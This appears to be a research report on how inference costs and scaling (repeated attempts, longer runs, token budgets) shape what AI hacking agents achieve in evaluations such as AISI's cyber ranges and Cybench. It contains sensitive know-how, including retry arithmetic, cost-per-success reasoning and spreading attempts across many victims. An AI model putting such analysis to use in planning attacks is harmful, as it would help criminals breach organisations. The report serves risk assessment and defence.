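# How the cost of running AI models changes who can use them for attacks

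## Background: tokens, attackers and the cost of an attack

Large AI models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude can write software, operate a computer and, with growing success, break into one. The developer pays for the computing power used to build a model, called training compute, before anyone uses the model. Running the finished model takes inference compute, which someone pays for each time the model does any work. People who attack computer networks with AI need only inference compute, and the companies that sell it publish their prices.

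Irregular, a company that tests what models can do for hackers, reported in late 2025 that scarce human talent had held back the most advanced attacks and that models can now replace part of that talent (*Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*). If so, attackers who lack skill can buy compute instead, and the limit on attackers may shift from expertise to money.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives a reason to think that many people will. AI may soon take over all the human work in an attack except naming targets and goals, and organisations that were never worth an attacker's time would then become worth attacking. But more compute can't yet make up for every missing skill. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, but none of the "Elite" ones at any budget the testers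 tried.

### Tokens and agents

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Input tokens are the text that goes into the model: instructions, files, the results of earlier commands. Output tokens are the text that the model produces, including its written reasoning, and they usually cost about five times as much. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and can reuse without repeating the work, so it costs a small fraction of the input price. OpenAI, in its rate card for business customers, adds the three together:

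cost = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

The same rate card lists models that differ a hundredfold in price. Near the top of the market, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and the software developer Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, give identical input and output prices for the two companies' leading models, both a fifth lower than for their predecessors. In US dollars per million tokens, late 2026:

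| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |

Cached input looks like a detail, but for hacking it may matter more than the headline price, because of how agents work. A chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools: the model proposes an action, such as a command to type, other software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model tries something else. Irregular describes skilled hacking in much the same terms, as a cycle of observing, guessing and testing. The loop ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or exhausts its token budget, the most tokens it may use on one attempt. (Some testers set the limit in dollars instead.)

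On each turn, the software sends the model the whole record of the work so far. *Mako* (2026) describes an agent for attacking web applications that used roughly a billion tokens on 104 test targets, at a total cost of $479. The model wrote only about 100 tokens per turn but received its instructions and the growing record each time, so about 95% of the tokens were input.

Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, and the model processes the whole record again at every turn. After 100 turns the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 5 million tokens of input. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples that total. Agent software slows the growth by condensing the record. In *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), a study of what AI agents cost in security work, the software did this whenever the record reached 90% of the length the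 model could take in at once.

A run of 10 million tokens, 95% of them input, costs $96 on GPT-6.2 Astra without caching, and $31 if nine-tenths of the input comes from the cache. At the prices of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, the same cached run would have cost $43. The run therefore became 28% cheaper when the headline price fell by 20%, and anyone who tracks only the headline price will underestimate how fast long attacks are getting cheaper.

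### The stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a security flaw, and an exploit is a working way to use one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Many intrusions need no exploit because a stolen password is enough.

An intrusion for profit has four broad stages. The attacker finds a way in, moves through the network towards something valuable, takes the data or locks the owner out of it, and gets paid. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, divides the sequence more finely, into 14 categories running from reconnaissance to "impact", meaning the damage itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use the catalogue to estimate how much harm AI might add. They assume that an attacker must succeed at every step the attack requires. This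 is a simplification, since real attackers can half-succeed or take optional steps, but it lets them calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each step.

An attacker who succeeds nine times in ten at three of the stages and one time in ten at the fourth will complete the whole attack about 7% of the time. Help that raises the success rate at the weak stage to nine in ten would increase this to 66%, while making one of the strong stages perfect would increase it to only 8%. AI's value to an attacker therefore depends heavily on whether it helps at the stage where that attacker usually fails.

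The stages also require different resources. Finding a way in takes labour if the attacker searches for a flaw, or money if they buy stolen credentials; Murray and colleagues model both kinds of attack. Moving through the network takes mostly skilled labour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this stage on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it.

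Stealing or locking data has tended to take time, because intruders must stay in a system long enough to learn which data is valuable. Each extra day gives someone another chance to notice them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that AI has substantially cut the time intruders need, and cites a security company's demonstration in which an agent extracted data orders of magnitude faster than attackers did before AI.

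*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because working out how to profit from each victim individually took too much labour. It predicts that agents will change this, since an agent can go through a company's documents, images and recordings and tailor the attack to what it finds. Hacking tests provide little evidence about this forecast. The MITRE catalogue stops at the damage, and AISI's ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network, so test results are strongest on the middle of an intrusion and weakest on how attackers get in and how they get paid.

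### Who attacks, and what counts as uplift

Novices have little training and depend on tools and instructions that other people wrote. Small-time criminals work alone or with a few partners, and often buy what they cannot make. Organised criminal groups divide the work among specialists and can run ransomware against large companies. Commercial hacking firms develop intrusion tools and sell them, chiefly to governments, but the tools sometimes spread further. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in 2024 that the spread of advanced intrusion tools was lowering the barrier for both criminals and states. States hack for espionage and sabotage as well as money. The head of the NCSC attributed three-quarters of the past year's attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure to states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five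 months*.

Murray and colleagues borrow a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists, at level one, to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, at level five. In their scenarios, phishing (tricking people with false messages) is at level one, data theft with bought credentials at level two, ransomware at level three, sabotage of infrastructure at level four and espionage at level five. The scale combines skill and resources into a single measure, which is reasonable as long as attackers with more of one also have more of the other. Cheap compute might weaken that link by letting attackers buy skill by the token. A gang with plenty of money and few experts would gain a great deal from this, much more than a gifted hobbyist with no money.

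Uplift is what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. A state agency that has a model do a job its own staff could have done saves money but gains no new ability, while a novice who gets the same result gains a lot. Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift: a higher chance that each attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to go after bigger or better-defended victims. An attacker can gain one without the others. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that the agents criminals now use exploit no new kinds of weakness and provide nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. The NCSC still saw uplift, because the agents work faster, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. On that account, attackers have so far gained more in volume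 than in new skill.

### Price per token, per attempt and per success

People who argue about whether AI makes hacking cheap often have different prices in mind. The price per token is the provider's listed rate. The price per attempt is the cost of one try at a task, which depends on both the number of tokens the agent uses and the price of each. The price per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

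The price of a token and the cost of an attempt can move in opposite directions. Willison gave several models the same trivial task, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, at different "effort" settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 12 cents at high effort and 89 cents at maximum, with the token price unchanged. Its predecessor's cost 18 cents at high effort and 63 cents at maximum, so at maximum effort the new model's drawing cost more even though its tokens were cheaper. These are single drawings and prove nothing about hacking, but they show that the token price alone is a poor guide to what a task will cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that both new models do better on demanding tasks while producing fewer output tokens. Where that holds, attempts get cheaper even if the token price stays the same.

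For a fixed number of tokens, the cost of an attempted attack depends mostly on the model. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These are prices per attempt, and an attempt may achieve nothing. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32, so the $46 run completed about a third of the attack.

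The average cost of a success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In tests that AISI reported in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the range "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. A success therefore cost about 1.7 times as much as an average attempt on the first range and 3.3 times as much on the second. If a model never succeeds, it has no cost per success, however cheap its tokens are.

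Kassianik and colleagues show how all three prices trade off against one another. They ran models on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver must recover a hidden piece of text, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made about 21 tool calls per attempt (a tool call is one command or script that the agent runs), and the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 145. Each DeepSeek call cost roughly a sixth as much, but the model needed seven times as many calls and solved fewer puzzles (86% against 94%), so it cost more per solved puzzle ($1.45 against $1.16). Even so, DeepSeek solved most of the puzzles by making many more calls, and that may be all that matters to an attacker who cannot get access to the stronger model.

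A price per success also means little without the success rate. When Kassianik and colleagues recalculated DeepSeek's results with a spending limit of $0.80, its price fell to $1.03 per solved puzzle, below GPT-5.5's, because the agent no longer spent money on the harder puzzles. It solved 76% of the puzzles instead of 86%, and the additional successes under the larger budget had cost about $4.60 each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest price in the study, $0.42, but it refused 106 of 117 attempts on safety grounds and solved only 9% of the puzzles. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model solved 87%, although the researchers caution that other things may have changed between the two runs.

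None of these figures measures the cost of a real attack. The Cybench costs cover the model's tokens, but not the computers the agent works on or the people who check its output. AISI's cyber ranges have no defenders trying to remove the intruder. Both omissions make the tests understate the cost of real attacks. But real attacks may also be easier than the tests, because a criminal can pick the easiest victim available, whereas a test assigns the agent its target. The NCSC thinks that basic security practice would have stopped nearly everything it has seen.

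## Why repeated attempts turn weak models into stronger ones

A model given the same task twice usually produces different text, because the software that runs it picks each token partly by chance. An agent that fails at a task may therefore succeed on the next run with nothing changed. An attacker who can pay for many runs needs only one of them to work, so a model too unreliable to depend on for a single attempt may still be good enough for the attack.

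### The arithmetic of trying again

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that 1 − p is the chance that it fails. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

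| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9 |

When attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail falls exponentially with the number of attempts. An agent that fails nine times in ten has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty attempts.

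Repeated attempts make a success more likely, but they do not lower its average cost. At $2 an attempt, a success costs $20 on average if each attempt has a 10% chance of working, and $200 if the chance is 1%. Most of that money pays for failed attempts. According to VentureBeat, the search in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost about $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost about $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

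By the same arithmetic, a weak model can be cheaper to use than a stronger one. If it succeeds a fifth as often but costs a tenth as much per attempt, each success costs half as much on average.

### From one task to a whole benchmark

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt solved it. The models are weak by today's standards. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 tried to repair real faults in open-source software (the benchmark SWE-bench Lite), and two very small models, Gemma-2B and Pythia-160M, tried programming contests and competition mathematics. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt average, as if all the problems in a benchmark were equally hard.

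| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula, if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | about 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) | about 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) | about 100% |

The 56% beat the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%, which came from a system built on two stronger models. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts with DeepSeek, at 0.7 cents each, repaired 29.6% of the faults. One attempt with GPT-4o cost 13 cents and repaired 24%, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 17 cents and repaired 26.7%. Each repaired fault therefore cost about 12 cents with DeepSeek, 54 with GPT-4o and 64 with Claude. But when Brown and colleagues compared a small and a large Llama model at equal compute, the large one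 was almost always the better choice for programming contests.

The gap between the last two columns needs explaining. The formula predicts exponential gains, but Brown and colleagues found that a much slower curve, a power law, fitted most of their results:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. That share therefore shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of attempts doubles, rather than each time one attempt is added.

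In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the slower curve by examining the Pythia results on 128 mathematics problems one problem at a time. The failure rate on every problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Only the average followed a power law, because the problems differed enormously in difficulty. The easy ones are solved within a few attempts, and after that the average depends on problems with a tiny p.

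Suppose the single-attempt success rate p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems in a benchmark. The average success rate is then 50%, and the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). After 10 attempts 9% remain unsolved, and after 100 attempts 1%. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, the single-attempt average would be the same, but only 0.1% would remain after 10 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only if it does. A smaller b means more very hard problems and slower gains.

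The shape of the curve alone could not have settled the matter, because *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a similar law in two ways, from a mixture of easy and hard problems and from correlated attempts. The problem-by-problem data favour the mixture.

In hacking tests, too, repeated attempts help less than the single-attempt success rate would suggest. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5% of software projects with one attempt and in over 33% with 30. If every attempt had a 5% chance of success on every project, the expected figure for 30 attempts would be 79%. The model succeeded quickly on some projects and rarely, if ever, on many others, so a benchmark average is a poor guide to how much repeated attempts will help against a particular target.

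### Knowing which attempt worked

Repeated attempts help little if the user cannot tell which ones succeeded. Brown and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model on mathematics problems. When they raised the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried selecting the right answer without an answer key, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. With the same increase in attempts, the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

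In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why voting stops improving results. As votes accumulate, the winner settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more attempts make it more certain to win. In the data they examined, a one-billion-parameter Llama model solved 88% of problems at least once in 256 attempts each, but its most common answer was correct for only 45%. Voting accuracy barely improved after about 64 attempts.

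A checker that accepts or rejects each attempt can do much better, provided it rarely accepts a wrong one. Suppose it accepts every correct result and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user stops at the first result it accepts. The chance that this result is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Making more attempts does not change the expected share of accepted results that are correct. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01) and the checker accepts 5% of wrong results (f = 0.05), only 17% of accepted results are correct, whether the user makes a hundred attempts or a million. With p = 0.3 and the same checker, 90% are correct. Faulty checks therefore do the most damage to weak models, which most need repeated attempts.

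In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a more thorough set on that program. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an unlimited budget. When the researchers assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for the weakest models it could be zero.

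*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) seems to report the opposite: wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Both findings can be true, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but the ones it makes are more plausible. Adding more AI judges may not help, since judges that miss the same errors can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. Bay and Yearick cite a test in which nine different judge models were worth only about two independent votes.

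In hacking, checking an attempt often takes almost no effort. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that an intruder usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, because the system grants access or the encrypted text becomes readable. The results in AISI's *More compute, more capability* fit this account. Extra compute helped most on tasks where agents could test their own work, including hacking, and did little on a set of healthcare questions, where every model soon stopped improving.

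Some hacking work has no automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded, or has one only at a later stage. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes using OpenAI's o3 model to look for flaws in part of the Linux operating system by reading its code. In 100 runs on code with a flaw Heelan already knew about, o3 found it 8 times, and 28 reports described flaws that did not exist. When he gave the model much more code to read at once, it found the known flaw once in 100 runs, though the other reports contained a real vulnerability that was new to him. At a success rate of 8% per run, about 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. At 1%, it takes 299 runs. Someone then has to sort the real reports from the false ones.

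By May 2026, that sorting had become the slow part of defenders' work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about a programme to find flaws in important software before attackers do, reports that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limit progress more than finding them. Attackers have less sorting to do because they can stop at the first flaw that works.

### What $36 of computing bought

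Wei and colleagues asked how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a small fixed budget and no outside help. The budget was eight hours' use of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at a rental cost of under $36. They considered five ways to spend it. The attacker can:

- make more attempts;
- allow more turns within each attempt;
- have the model revise its own instructions after a failure;
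- train the model further on its own successful runs;
- have the model redesign the procedure that the agent follows.

The agent ran on an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and the researchers compared the methods on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. A single attempt solved 58% of them on average. The best use of the budget improved on that by more than 40%, which implies a success rate above 80%. Revising the instructions after each failure did better than simply trying again, presumably because the agent stopped repeating the same mistakes. Plain repetition and more turns also produced large gains, although agents with more turns sometimes got stuck issuing the same command over and over. (The next section takes up longer runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that in programming contests they soon gain no faster than independent attempts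 do.)

Training could make repeated attempts less useful. The model that trained longest did better on its first attempt at the practice puzzles, but it gained less from making many attempts because they had become so alike.

None of the five methods requires the attacker to know anything about hacking. That matters more than the exact percentage, which came from easy puzzles and a model that is now outdated. Anthropic later reported larger gains on a harder test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of known vulnerabilities in real software with a limit of $2 each, and 66.7% when the testers removed the limit and allowed 30 attempts, at about $45 per vulnerability. Some of that gain may come from removing the limit, which allowed longer attempts, rather than from repetition.

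A better model can make repeated attempts unnecessary. On the Cybench puzzles, Anthropic found that one attempt by Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than ten attempts by Opus 4.1, the company's leading model from two months earlier.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that runs of the same agent can share hidden conditions, such as the wording of the instructions, and proves that this can make the true success rate lower than the formula's figure, but never higher. The effect may be small. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of the same model on the same mathematics problems and estimated a correlation of about 0.0007 between attempts at a single problem. The correlation might well be higher for agents that work for hours with the same faulty tool. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure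 Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failures were correlated in programs that models wrote, though less so for stronger models.

Not knowing p is probably a bigger problem for an attacker than correlation. Each failure is evidence that the target is hard. If every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely at first, then after n failures the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2), which is 10% after eight failures and 1% after 98. An attacker with other targets should often move on long before the point where the formula predicts success.

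For some tasks p, the chance of success on a single attempt, may be zero, and then more attempts don't help. All eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested on programming contest problems failed every problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. But failures alone can't prove that p is zero. Ten failures in a row rule out little, since p could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 failures, that limit falls to 0.03%.

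A near-zero chance of success per attempt (p) also depends on the model as much as on the task. In Irregular's tests on real systems, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not identified, although neither model solved an "Elite" challenge.

Repetition is hardest against live targets because they can retain the effects of earlier attempts. A login page may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and a network may block the address an attack came from. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets one attempt at such systems, but can restart work such as studying a copy of a program on their own computer.

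A less strict assumption is that each failed attempt has a chance d of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The attacker's chance of ever getting in is then p / (p + (1 − p) × d), the same expression as for a faulty checker. If p is 0.01 and one failure in twenty raises the alarm, the attacker gets in 17% of the time, however much compute they can afford. Without the alarm, an attacker who kept trying would always get in eventually.

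*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested how active defence affects an AI attacker. On undefended simulated networks, the attacking agent achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals, depending on the network. When the researchers added AI agents that secured the machines, watched for intruders and responded, the attacker achieved between 0% and 55%. On one network of 6 machines and another of 30, the best defence reduced the attacker's success from 100% to 0%. Because the defenders also fixed weaknesses, the drop does not measure the effect of alarms alone. Many real organisations also have nobody watching their networks so closely.

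An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that agents working across thousands of targets can remain profitable with low success rates. A criminal who makes one attempt on each of 1,000 companies, with a 1% chance of success each time, can expect to get into about ten, and loses little if the other 990 raise the alarm. A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry has only a 1% chance in total if the first failure will alert the ministry.

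## What longer runs achieve in hacking tests

An attacker who gets only one try at a target can still spend more on it by letting the agent work longer. Researchers call this serial scaling. The agent uses the extra tokens within a single run, where it can explore, notice a mistake and try something else. The alternative, parallel scaling, spreads the same tokens over repeated attempts.

Until late 2025, longer runs did little to improve hacking agents' results. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, many earlier models lost track of their own work, recovered badly from errors and planned poorly, so larger budgets mostly added cost without improving results. Models released around November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. An attacker who can afford a larger budget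 needs no extra skill to raise it.

### One long run or ten short ones

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run that could use a fixed total number of tokens with ten short runs that could each use a tenth of that total. They counted the ten as a success if any one of them worked. They did not make this comparison on hacking tasks. Their closest data come from TerminalBench, where an agent does technical jobs by typing commands into a computer. With 10 million tokens in total, the ten short runs solved 72% of the tasks on average and the long run solved 66%. With less than about 5 million in total, the long run did better, because a tenth of the tokens was too little to make progress.

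The results were very different on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level academic questions that the models answered without tools. Ten short runs pulled ahead at a total of about 219,000 tokens, and at 5 million they led by 61% to 42%. Answering an exam question does not depend on an hour of earlier work, so starting over loses little progress.

Each step of a network intrusion depends on the ones before it. In AISI's tests, no model finished the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would have cost as much as one run of 100 million, but none of them would have finished the network.

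McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget into shorter runs, on all five benchmarks they compared. On TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

But in some long runs, the agent makes a mistake that more tokens can't fix. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget for each run increased. With a small budget, few runs succeed, and with a very large one, much of the money goes to agents that made a fatal mistake long ago. An attacker who can restart freely would therefore spend the least per success by stopping each unsuccessful run near the budget where that cost is lowest, then starting again.

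### The log-linear law

For the March study, AISI allowed agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own. Both used software that condensed the record of the work as it grew. About 8% of AISI's tasks gave way only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average success rate roughly followed what researchers call a log-linear law:

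S = a + b × log(T)

Here S is the success rate, T is the number of tokens per attempt, and a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Because log(2T) equals log(T) + log(2), each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points to S.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, an attacker would need about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt to gain another 30 points.

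The law can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Since it describes a whole set of tasks, the mix of tasks may explain much of its shape. AISI suggests that each larger budget lets the model solve some longer tasks. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of tasks that take one to two hours, two to four hours, and four to eight hours, and that a task needs tokens in proportion to its length. Each doubling of the budget then adds the same number of solvable tasks, which gives the straight line that the law describes. With the same model, a test with few long tasks would produce a curve that flattens early. The constant b therefore depends partly on which tasks the testers chose.

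McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models from April 2025 to April 2026 on 71 of AISI's hacking puzzles. At 50 million tokens, the success rates of all ten were still rising by more than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in token budget. Almost without exception, newer models' success rates rose more steeply with extra tokens. Newer models also solved harder puzzles, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on the ones they solved. However, across its test suites, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

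Attackers can partly make up for a weak model by buying more compute, but the same money buys more improvement for someone who already has a strong model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that for AI tasks in general, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. It needs even more on long, hard tasks.

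### "The Last Ones"

Hacking puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas "The Last Ones" requires an agent to combine many. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts with no passwords and must cross four connected subnetworks to steal data from a protected internal database.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The 59% gain seems to have come from Opus 4.6, which averaged about 16 steps with the larger budget. No model finished until Anthropic's Mythos Preview did in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos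 Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from a tenfold increase in its token budget. If that rate continued, it would need roughly a billion tokens to average the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. Two months of model progress therefore helped about as much as ten times the compute. Opus 4.6 would need tens of billions of tokens to average all 32 steps, if it could complete the last ones at all.

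That assumption is doubtful, because the steps are not equally hard. The best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32, or 69%. AISI judged that those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need for the whole attack, or 43%. (AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 complete attacks in 10 runs, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave the figure as 3 in 10. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had reached 6 in 10. Ten runs can show that a model is able to complete an attack, but they are too few to measure how often it succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap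 widely, so the results do not establish which model is the better attacker.

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. The best models of early 2026 averaged fewer than two steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there too, although AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the failure says little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in May. (The next section covers Zero Energy, a hardened range that models beat later in the year.)

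### Time horizons depend on the budget

Step counts on one network are hard to compare with results from other tests, so many researchers measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. This method comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR assigns each of 228 software tasks the time a professional would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which was four minutes for GPT-4.

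*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) applied the method to hacking. It found that in June 2025 the best models had a horizon of six minutes with one attempt per task, and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The firm estimated that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

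AISI uses a stricter standard, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin.

All these figures depend on how many tokens the testers allowed. The first row below comes from Lyptus, and the other two from AISI's mid-2026 study, *More compute, more capability*.

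| What was measured | Success rate | Horizon with the smaller budget | Horizon with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | 10.5 hours (10 million) |
| One recent leading model | 80% | about 40 minutes (2.5 million) | about 4 hours (50 million) |
| The strongest models | 80% | about 2 hours (2.5 million) | about 14 hours (50 million) |

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that rate, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months on the small budget would double about every three months on the large one. Anyone who looks only at low-budget scores will underestimate both what a well-funded attacker can do now and how quickly that is changing.

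The longest horizons are uncertain. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes a human 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The 10.5-hour figure from Lyptus is also an extrapolation. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of that study, lists no task longer than 6.8 hours. It also reports that when Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex a larger budget, it reran only the tasks the model had failed, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt.

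### From human hours to tokens

Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, AISI compared the time a skilled human needs with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to succeed. The two followed a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^β

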